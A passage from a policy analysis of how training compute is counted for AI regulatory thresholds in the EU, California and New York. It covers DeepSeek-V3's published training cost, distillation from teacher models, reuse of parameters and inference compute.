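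For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower definition that counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which is 0.8 × 10^25 in this ledger. A single model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines, so anyone comparing published figures needs to know which definition the developer used.

Under the rule from Erben and colleagues, the total rises from 0.8 × 10^25 to 0.95 × 10^25 if the synthetic data depends on the model's current state. But they also propose that developers need not track techniques in detail if these add up to less than 20 per cent of training compute. The synthetic data is about 16 per cent of the higher total, so the developer could certify that it is minor and leave it out, returning the total to 0.8 × 10^25, unless the regulator specifically asked for it.

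Erben and colleagues chose 20 per cent because their two estimation methods still differ by roughly that much after averaging. They consider such errors tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, which is reasonable for sorting models into broad groups. But the EU has a single threshold, at 10^25, so a developer with a true total of almost 1.25 × 10^25 could leave out just under a fifth of it and report a figure below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum allows only approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent, so the same tactic would work only for true totals up to about 1.05 × 10^25.

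The American state laws leave even more to interpretation. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, discarded branches or experiments. If every number in the ledger were ten times as large, the developer would face the same problem at the law's 10^26 threshold. It could argue that its total was 0.8 × 10^26, and a regulator who wanted to count the rest would have to argue that "training" covers it.

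The European rules on counting did not change in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, describes no change to how developers count compute. The Commission's website still has the July 2025 guidelines, though the Commission has said that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. A formal technical standard is also some way off. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models.

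### Arguments for narrow and wide counts

General research is hard to assign to individual models, which is a good argument for a narrow count. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to find a better way to adjust parameters during training, then uses the method in five models. Adding the full amount to each model would count the same work five times. Dividing it among the models requires knowing how many will use the method, and each model's share changes whenever the company starts another. If the company publishes the method, competitors benefit from the research without having any of it in their totals.

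A wide count can also put a weaker model over the threshold while a better one stays under it. A newcomer might use 9 × 10^24 FLOP on its final run and 3 × 10^24 on experiments to learn how to train a large model. An established rival that learned this years ago might use 9.9 × 10^24 on its final run and almost nothing on experiments, and its model would probably be better. Only the newcomer would pass 10^25. It would face the heavier duties because it was inexperienced, and it could avoid them by experimenting less and taking more risks with the final run.

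Counting development activities also creates paperwork, and a small company may have no system for deciding which of its hundreds of experiments belong to which model. Erben and colleagues want to limit the tracking burden by concentrating on large amounts of compute. They also warn that thresholds can discourage research into promising techniques that are still expensive to run.

Counting a wide range of activities takes less paperwork than it might seem, because a company that runs its own chips or rents them already knows how many chip-hours it used. Erben and colleagues note that hardware-based estimates typically capture all the computation, whatever the technique, but cannot show what each operation was used for. A developer can therefore get a wide total by starting with all its chip-hours and subtracting obvious exceptions, such as hours spent serving customers. To get a narrow total,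 it has to sort the work into categories, and an auditor has to check the sorting.

Regulators can also adjust the threshold to suit the activities they count. In the ledger, the widest total is about 1.8 times the narrowest. If that ratio were typical, a regulator could adopt the wide count and raise the threshold to 1.8 × 10^25 without covering many more models. This would not help the newcomer with unusually high research costs, but it would address the complaint that a wide count inevitably covers smaller companies.

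The main objection to counting only a narrow set of activities is that developers can move work into activities that aren't counted, which is the concern behind Casper and colleagues' principle. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that every definition gives developers a reason to move work in this way.

Leaving work uncounted is a more serious problem when that work can replace counted work, as synthetic data often can. A developer that spends more on generating and selecting good training text may be able to shorten its pre-training run and still get an equally capable model. If only pre-training counts, the reported total falls even though the real total does not. Experiments are a poorer substitute because they can show engineers how to train more efficiently, but the developer still has to train the model.

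Discarded branches fall somewhere in between, and the argument about general research does not justify excluding them. Each branch began as a copy of the model the company was building, so it clearly belongs to that model. But this compute can be hard to predict. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows its model will pass the threshold about one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. By then the developer has finished most of its small experiments, but it cannot know how many branches it will abandon. It would have to allow for some in its first estimate and correct the figure later.

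These differences support a boundary close to the European Commission's, except that developers would also count discarded branches and any synthetic data they generated themselves, even if they published it. They would leave out general experiments unless parameters or data from those experiments went into the final model. On the invented ledger, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

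## DeepSeek-V3 and the six-million-dollar figure

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It performed about as well as the leading American models of the time. The company estimated that the chip-hours used in the official training would have cost about $6 million at an assumed rental price. Many people mistook this figure for the cost of building the model.

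### The published sum

DeepSeek broke the number down by stage in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |

The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. Context extension is extra training that lets a model handle longer texts. Pre-training makes up 96 per cent of the total. It took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips processed all 14.8 trillion tokens in just under two months.

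Anyone can check whether those hours are plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the parameter-based formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

To do that much arithmetic in 2.66 million hours, the chips would have needed a utilisation of about 35 per cent, a little less than Meta reported for Llama 3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general scaling formula instead and estimated 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million hours. It put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing.

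So the six-million-dollar figure is believable as the cost of one training run. DeepSeek also had little reason to avoid a legal threshold, because the run used only a third of the EU's compute threshold and the EU's obligations for model developers would not take effect for another eight months.

### What the sum leaves out

In the sentence after the total, DeepSeek says the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, engineers train a model with and without a feature to see whether it helps.

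The technical report describes enough of these experiments to estimate part of the missing cost. To test a new way of spreading work evenly among V3's experts, DeepSeek trained two models with 2.4 billion active parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens each, and two with 20.9 billion on 578 billion tokens each. Those four runs used about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek made similar comparisons to test predicting more than one token at a time and doing the arithmetic at lower precision. If each comparison took one run per version, the tests of all three features used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of the final run. At the same rental price and efficiency, that would add about $1 million.

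That is only the work DeepSeek wrote up in detail. Ideas it tried and dropped would add more, as would the research behind its earlier model V2, which supplied much of V3's design. But DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy during V3's pre-training, so the total doesn't leave out any discarded training from that run.

The $10,000 figure for post-training looks especially narrow. It pays for 5,000 chip-hours, or about two and a half hours on the whole cluster. During post-training, DeepSeek trained specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, used them to write examples for V3, fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, and applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later reported spending 5,000 chip-hours just on creating the fine-tuning data for another model, so the V3 figure probably excludes much of the work of creating the examples.

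DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, and the $2 per hour is an assumed rental price for an H800. A market rent normally covers some of the cost of buying and running a chip, but here only for the hours counted, not for the hours when the chips sit idle. It is also a poor guide to how much money a company needs to get started. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million before DeepSeek trained anything.

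Like any cost calculated from chip-hours, the total leaves out salaries. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated DeepSeek's staff at about 150. At an illustrative $200,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, more than five times the total. The total also leaves out pay for the human annotators who checked some of V3's training examples.

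### The R1 model

DeepSeek trained V3 partly on solutions that a version of R1, its reasoning model, had written. Casper and colleagues use this as their example of how distillation can hide costs. They point out that the $6 million figure excludes the compute used to train R1 and conclude that the whole project looked far cheaper than it was.

They are right that the figure excludes R1. How much that matters depends on which version of R1 DeepSeek used to help train V3, because the version it released in January 2025 was itself built from V3. DeepSeek made that version by further training V3-Base, which is V3 after pre-training but before post-training. It also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data, so it must have finished that version after assembling the data.

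V3's teacher was probably an earlier version of R1. In the technical report, DeepSeek calls it "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" and does not identify its base model. If DeepSeek built the teacher on V3-Base, the $5.6 million includes the teacher's pre-training and excludes only its reinforcement learning and other later training. If DeepSeek used an older base model, the figure also excludes that model's pre-training.

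DeepSeek tested the method on V2.5, the model before V3. Learning from the teacher raised that model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent, and on a coding test from 31.1 to 37.4 per cent.

DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described the model in the journal *Nature*. The supplement to their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, again assumes a rent of $2 an hour:

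| Item | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

This total leaves out V3-Base, the model on which R1 was built. It also leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

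If V3's teacher started from V3-Base and cost about as much as the released R1, including it would raise V3's total by 5 per cent, from $5.58 million to $5.87 million. This increase is less than a third of the estimate above for the ablation experiments. Casper and colleagues' general argument about distillation is good, but on these numbers the R1 teacher accounts for little of what the $6 million figure omits. It would account for much more if it started from an older base model.

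DeepSeek also included more in R1's published cost than in V3's. About 70 per cent of R1's total is for its predecessor, R1-Zero, and a separate line covers making the training data. Training R1 itself cost only $82,000. If DeepSeek had counted V3 the same way, it would have included the models that wrote V3's training examples.

### How the limits disappeared

DeepSeek bears a little of the responsibility for what happened next. It called the $5.576 million its "total training costs", and in the report's abstract it gave the chip-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning the exclusions. But it did state them in the same paragraph as the dollar figure.

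Early readers mostly compared like with like. When V3 came out, the programmer Simon Willison called the training cost by far the most interesting detail and noted that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison was reasonable because both chip-hour counts covered the training of a particular model.

The figure reached a much larger audience in January 2025, after the release of R1. CTV News later recounted that investors around the world sold technology stocks because they worried that cheap Chinese models would threaten companies such as Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that people discussing R1 often confused its reinforcement learning with the pre-training of V3. By the end of the month, Patel and colleagues were objecting to headlines that gave $6 million as the training cost. They compared this to treating the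 price of one part in a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

People then compared the number with costs that may have covered different things. *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic survey of language models, contrasts V3's $5.6 million with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. CTV News cites a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. In that remark, Altman didn't say whether the figure included experiments or salaries. GPT-4 was also an older model, and Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. Some of the gap would therefore have existed even if every company had counted costs the same way.

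The same thing happened to R1's $294,000 figure. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says in its text that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading says the company made the model "for $300,000". The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* likewise mentions only in the body that the figure excludes V3. The subheading of ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* says DeepSeek built an industry-leading model "on a pittance".

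None of this required anyone to deceive anyone. A single dollar amount fits in a headline, and a list of exclusions doesn't.

### Wider estimates

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated what DeepSeek had spent as a company. They believed it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and the weaker H20s. They put its spending on chips at more than $500 million, its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They based these estimates on SemiAnalysis's research into the chip market, and DeepSeek has not published accounts that could confirm them.

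The estimates don't give the cost of V3 either. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, and the two companies used them for trading, serving customers, research and training. Quoting $1.6 billion as the cost of V3 would therefore overstate it, just as quoting $6 million understates it.

A more useful comparison is how much of a company's research computing goes into the final training runs of the models it releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this for three companies:

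| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch AI had relied on press reports of its computing bills. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs for all three companies by converting the FLOP for each released model into chip-hours, using a range of plausible utilisation rates, and pricing each chip-hour at roughly $1.50 to $3.

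The percentages are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu could only estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the company's share drops to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers computing it bought from other companies but not the hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower. The percentages are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips running experiments are idle more often than chips in a carefully planned final run.

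DeepSeek might have differed from all three. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can copy what works and skip some experiments, which would raise the share going to final runs. MiniMax's figure fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not.

If V3's official training accounted for the same share of research spending as the final runs at these companies, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. As a rough check on that range, the official training would have kept all 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster busy for about 57 days, or 16 per cent of a year. At $2 per chip-hour, a full year on the same chips would cost $36 million. That figure gives a more realistic idea of the scale than $6 million does, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek spent that much on V3, since it was developing other models too.

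If experiments used chips as efficiently as final runs, applying the same shares to V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would give a total of between 1.5 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold of 10^25. If experiments were less efficient, the total would be lower, and the bottom of the range might fall below the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, DeepSeek could leave out most of the experiments, and V3 would probably remain well below the threshold.

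## Counting the models that a model was built from

Developers rarely build a model from scratch. They may train it on a stronger model's outputs, as DeepSeek did with V3, or start from an existing model's parameters. Either way, the new model benefits from earlier computation, and a counting rule has to specify how much of it to include in the new model's total.

### What a student gets from its teacher

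In ordinary pre-training, a model gets only one continuation of each stretch of text. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", the model learns that "Paris" came next, but not that "Lyon" would have been a better guess than "banana". A teacher model can supply that information because it gives every possible next token a probability. A student model trained on these probabilities, known as soft labels, learns more from each token.

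Once a reasoning model has found a way to solve hard problems through reinforcement learning, it can also serve as a teacher. Its developer can have it write out a million correct solutions, and a student can learn the method from them without repeating the search. The student needs only the teacher's text, so this works even for a developer that has to buy access to the teacher.

Erben and colleagues divide the compute behind a student model trained on a teacher's outputs into three parts: training the teacher, running it to produce the data, and training the student on that data. Everyone agrees that training the student counts. A rule can count only that, add the compute used to produce the data, or also add some or all of the compute used to train the teacher.

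In the invented ledger, the developer used 8 units of 10^24 FLOP to train its model and 1.5 to make synthetic data, and the European threshold was 10. Suppose that a teacher wrote the synthetic data, and that training the teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30 units. Leaving out experiments and discarded branches, the three totals are:

| What counts | Student's training | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's training | Total |
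|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the teacher | 8 | 0 | 0 | **8** |
| The teacher's outputs | 8 | 1.5 | 0 | **9.5** |
| Outputs and all of the teacher's training | 8 | 1.5 | 30 | **39.5** |

The student is under the threshold on the first two counts and almost four times over it on the third. Counting even a tenth of the teacher's training would bring the total to 12.5.

The first two totals will often be closer together than they are here, because running a teacher takes far less compute than training it. Generating a million solutions of 5,000 tokens each with a teacher that has 100 billion active parameters takes about 10^21 FLOP. That is a ten-thousandth of the European threshold, yet such solutions could noticeably improve a student.

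### How the rules treat teachers

| Rule | Teacher's training | Teacher's outputs | Outputs bought from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, final guidelines | Left out | Counted unless public | Apparently the same |
| California, and New York as amended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Frontier Model Forum | Left out | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Erben and colleagues | Left out, unless teacher and student train each other | Counted only if tailored to the student | Same test |
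| Casper and colleagues | Counted, unless the teacher is free and open | Counted | Counted, using estimates where necessary |

The Commission excludes "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" without explaining why. It seems to have changed its position. Casper and colleagues, writing before the final version came out, listed the draft guidelines as support for counting teacher models. Orrick, a law firm, compared the two versions in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) and also found that the Commission's position had changed on several points.

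The law firm DLA Piper tells its clients that the compute count for a distilled version of a general-purpose model must take into account the FLOP used to create the original, but the annex on counting suggests that it need not.

Some of the confusion may come from another part of the guidelines, where the European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. It mentions distillation as one technique that makes the boundaries hard to draw. If a company compresses its own 3 × 10^25 FLOP model into a smaller one, the smaller one might therefore still be the same model in law, with the same duties. But a lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, and the student in the ledger had its own run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so it looks like a new model with a new total.

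The state laws contain even less on the subject. Under the New York State Senate's amended definition, which follows California's, a developer counts the original training run and any later changes it makes to "a preceding foundation model". This covers a developer that starts from an older model's parameters, but not obviously one that trains a new model on an older model's answers.

### The clause that New York dropped

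The original version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had a rule for distillation. A model counted as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, or if its developer distilled it from such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

At $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's threshold was therefore far lower than the teacher's, but high enough to exclude hobbyists and most university projects. The legislature checked whether the teacher was a frontier model, then set a separate minimum for the student instead of adding the two models' compute together.

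The drafting left several gaps:

- The definition of distillation covered only supervised learning, in which a student learns from examples. A developer that used a teacher to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning could argue that the clause did not apply.
- The student had to be smaller than its teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could dispute either point.
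- The teacher had to meet the 10^26 test itself. A student's own student would escape, however capable it was.
- The $5 million covered only the final training run, so it left out the cost of running the teacher.

The duties also applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company that had distilled a single model for $6 million and trained no others would have had no duties. The clause therefore mainly stopped large companies from avoiding the duties by distilling their own best models into smaller ones.

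The distillation clause was still in the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A month later, *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Burgher Gray, criticised the clause under the heading "The Knowledge Distillation Trap". Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, and the new definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause.

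She may not have objected to the distillation clause itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her more general complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her remedy was to align the law with California's, which had no such clause.

### The Tülu example

Erben and colleagues tested their counting rule on Tülu 405B because its developer, AllenAI, had published the training recipe. They looked at one stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the kinds of answers graders prefer.

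AllenAI begins with a model that has finished pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning, and keeps a frozen copy called the reference model. The reference model and a pool of outside models answer a set of prompts. Another strong model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, grades the answers, and AllenAI pairs some useful answers with less useful ones. The reference model and the model in training each calculate their probability of giving each answer. AllenAI's software then adjusts the parameters of the model in training so that it favours the better answer more strongly than the reference model does.

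| By-product | Does its compute count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers, grades and pairs | No | Another developer could reuse them |
| Outside models | No | They only helped to make reusable data |
| Reference model | Already in the total | It is an earlier stage of the same model |
| Reference model's probabilities | Yes | They are useful only for training this model |
| Probabilities from the model in training | Yes | They are part of each parameter update |

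The compute that counts is tiny. The reference model adds 2 operations per parameter for each token to the usual 6, so about 150 million tokens require:

8 × (1.5 × 10^8) × (4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

The model's original training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 80,000 times as much as this stage. Under the 20 per cent allowance that Erben and colleagues propose, AllenAI would not normally have to track this stage. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

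Erben and colleagues leave out reusable data partly because any developer could train on it and partly because it may have too many sources to trace. UltraFeedback, a similar collection of graded answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed models with undisclosed compute. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's training compute contributed to a student's improvement, even with perfect records.

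But whether data could help another model doesn't affect how much it helped this one. In the Tülu case, the rule counts a small calculation by the reference model and leaves out everything that went into GPT-4o. The test is also hard to apply to soft labels. Erben and colleagues count the compute that produces soft labels because they consider the labels specific to the student, although a second student that used the same tokens could learn from a stored copy. They list distillation among the questions that still need work.

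### Starting from existing parameters

Current laws deal better with developers that reuse a model's parameters. The European Commission tells developers to count the compute used to train any parameters that they merge into a new model or use as its starting point. If a company merged ten models that each took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the company joined the ten models in a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 9 × 10^24, reasoning that ten combined models are not ten times as capable as one. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, and suggest revisiting it if that happens. The Commission's rule is safer, because a developer can already argue that a model over the threshold is too weak to pose a systemic risk.

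Reusing a model can also reduce the compute a developer needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates of these savings and proposes legal adjustments for three methods.

Their best-known proposal concerns fine-tuning. They wanted American regulators to ignore it until it added up to more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. To get this number, they used DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of how prediction error falls as compute grows. Errors in that data varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so they looked for a fall of 2 per cent, which they could be confident was real. With the study's scaling exponent of 0.15, the compute has to grow by a factor of:

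0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they rounded up to 15.

The arithmetic is right for additional pre-training, but fine-tuning uses specially chosen data. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite large gains from 1 per cent or less. Their rule would also allow a developer to add 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning to a pre-training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and report only the pre-training. The EU and California now count all of the developer's fine-tuning, so adopting the rule would weaken their laws.

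Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar kinds of reuse save up to a factor of about 10. The clearest tenfold results come from reinforcement learning. In a 2018 study, agents that learned from teachers matched agents trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. A 2022 study found that reusing earlier agents saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match their performance, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it.

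The evidence for language models is weaker. Several of the examples compare only the sizes of the teacher and student models. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. A smaller model takes less compute to run, but its size does not show how much compute its developer saved in reaching a given level of ability. In the most direct comparison, from 2023, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less training compute, which is a 2.5-fold saving rather than a tenfold one.

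The third method, model expansion, adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger result. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20 to 76 per cent, from studies published between 2022 and 2024. The highest figure comes from an image model, and the same technique saved 39 per cent on BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018. They suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious. That would be a mistake where the law already counts the starting model's compute, because any remaining saving is then a real gain in efficiency. A regulator that set a special threshold for this technique would have to consider one for every other efficient technique.

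Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings. DeepSeek's late-2024 test of distillation on V2.5 used a much larger model than most of these studies, but it measured the improvement in scores rather than the compute saved. A tenfold saving is therefore a plausible upper estimate for some kinds of reuse, but it is too uncertain for a fixed conversion rate in law.

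### The double-counting objection

Suppose a law always added the teacher's training compute to the student's total. A company that had trained a teacher with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might use it to make ten small models for phones, each with 10^22 FLOP of its own training. Each phone model would have an official total of just over 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The official totals for all eleven models would add up to about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, although the company had used only about 3 × 10^25.

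The totals would also be a poor measure of the models' capabilities. A phone model with 10^22 FLOP of its own training is far less capable than a model trained directly with 3 × 10^25, but the two would look the same to a regulator. The company would have to evaluate all ten phone models for systemic risks that most of them could not pose. It might stop distilling and serve customers with the large model instead, which takes more electricity to run.

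If a phone model helped to train another model, that model would also inherit the original teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and so would any model it later helped to train. Two models can also be used to train each other, and a careless rule would then count the same training runs repeatedly. Because the internet contains a lot of AI-generated text, a strict rule could treat nearly every new language model as a student of several older ones.

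Part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because a threshold applies to each model separately and no regulator needs the totals for all models to add up to the compute the industry used. Counting one teacher in ten students' totals is a problem only if it puts the wrong students over the threshold. A rule can also avoid loops by counting each training run once per model. The serious difficulty is that counting the teacher's full compute adds the same amount to every student's total, even though some students gain a great deal from the teacher and others very little.

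Regulators could divide the teacher's compute among its students, but the shares would keep changing, as they would for general research. With five students, the one in the ledger would have a total of 15.5. With 60, its total would be exactly 10, which is not over the threshold. A company could therefore avoid exceeding the threshold by distilling dozens of tiny, unwanted models.

Casper and colleagues count the teacher's full compute but exempt free, open resources, partly because anyone can use them and partly because their records are often poor. The exemption covers ordinary internet text and open models. It affects risk less than it might seem to, because a dangerous open teacher is already available to everyone. To stop a developer from exempting its own teacher by publishing it, they suggest still counting anything the developer released in the six months before the project began.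 Few frontier companies would want to give their rivals a strong model and then wait half a year. However, a private teacher's full compute would still count toward the phone models.

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two other solutions. One is to regulate a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the company never released the teacher. This would cover a company that trains a large model in secret and sells only its student, but it would also cover the phone models. The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for any model that reuses another, which in Europe would mean 10^24 FLOP. That would exclude the phone models but include a modest model with an equally modest teacher, since a run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

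The two solutions work better together. A regulator could cover a student only if its teacher is above 10^25 FLOP and its own total, including the teacher's outputs, is above 10^24. This would cover the student in the ledger but not the phone models. Nobody would have to divide the teacher's compute or decide how much of it the student had absorbed. New York's original clause had a similar structure, and a new version could fix its gaps by covering teachers that act as graders and treating a covered student as a possible teacher. The new version should apply only to outputs that a developer deliberately generated or obtained for training, so that stray text from the internet would not trigger it.

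The lower figure of 10^24 is a judgement. Some weak student models would exceed it, and their developers would need a way to show that the models pose little risk, as developers already have in Europe.

### When the teacher belongs to somebody else

A full count is easier when one company owns both models. A developer that trains on a competitor's outputs knows which outputs it used, but not how much compute went into the model that produced them. The competitor knows the compute but can only guess what its customers did with the outputs.

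Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of computing when a developer has bought a model's outputs openly. A developer that spent $1 million on a teacher's outputs could calculate that the same money would rent 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The estimate is rough, because the price also includes the seller's profit and other costs, but an auditor can check the invoice. The combined test requires even less information about the teacher's training, because the developer only has to learn whether the teacher is above the threshold. A regulator that has received the owner's notification could confirm this without revealing the total.

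Neither method works if the developer conceals the teacher model. A company that broke another company's terms of use to collect training data is unlikely to list that data in a compute report. Burgher Gray noted that New York has no practical way to obtain records from a Chinese developer with no American presence.

American lawmakers have so far treated the problem as theft. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists a House bill meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. A committee voted in April to send an amended version to the full House. For a regulator trying to count the compute behind a student model, the best evidence may be the teacher model's query logs, which belong to a company with a strong interest in reporting its rival.

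## Capability that training compute does not capture

Even if a developer counts every teacher model and discarded branch and reports the total honestly, the model could be more dangerous than one would expect from that total. The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year because developers find better methods and data. Patel and colleagues cited a fourfold yearly saving. At that rate, abilities that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when the American threshold first appeared, would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, or about an eighth of the European threshold.

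This is drift rather than manipulation, because the developer has counted correctly but the threshold has become a poorer guide to capability since lawmakers chose it. As models become more efficient, a regulator has to move the threshold or add another test. A tighter definition of training compute doesn't correct for drift, although it can stop a developer from leaving out a teacher model.

Within weeks of California passing SB 53, the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could bring riskier models under the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It also gave an example of a risk that compute doesn't track. DeepSeek's latest models were below the threshold, yet a US government testing centre found them far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

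### Training less and reasoning longer

A trained model can often improve an answer by working on it for longer, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by attempting a problem a hundred times and keeping the best attempt. The thresholds don't count the computation this takes, called inference compute, unless a developer trains a model on the results.

Pistillo and Villalobos treat this as a loophole, because a developer can train a smaller model and make up the difference each time somebody uses it. They give rough exchange rates, which they took from a July 2023 study by Epoch AI:

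| Type of task | Extra inference compute per request | Training compute saved at equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

At these rates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 on general tasks if it used a few hundred times as much computation per answer. The gains usually level off beyond that point, but they continue for longer in mathematics and coding, probably because software can often check which of many attempts is right. On one mathematics benchmark, making ten times as many attempts helped about as much as using five times the training compute.

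These are early estimates. The Epoch AI study came out before developers began training models specifically to reason at length, and Pistillo and Villalobos noted that OpenAI's o1, one of the first such models, could make the technique more important. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make better use of a long chain of reasoning, so the rates for a current model could be quite different.

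The multiples in the table start from a baseline, which depends on the size of the model. Suppose a developer follows DeepMind's Chinchilla study and uses about 20 training tokens per parameter. The usual formula then becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

A run of 10^24 FLOP gives a model with about 91 billion parameters. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, or roughly 1.8 × 10^11, which Pistillo and Villalobos round to 10^11. Because training compute grows with the square of the model's size, a run 100 times larger gives a model that uses only ten times as much compute per token.

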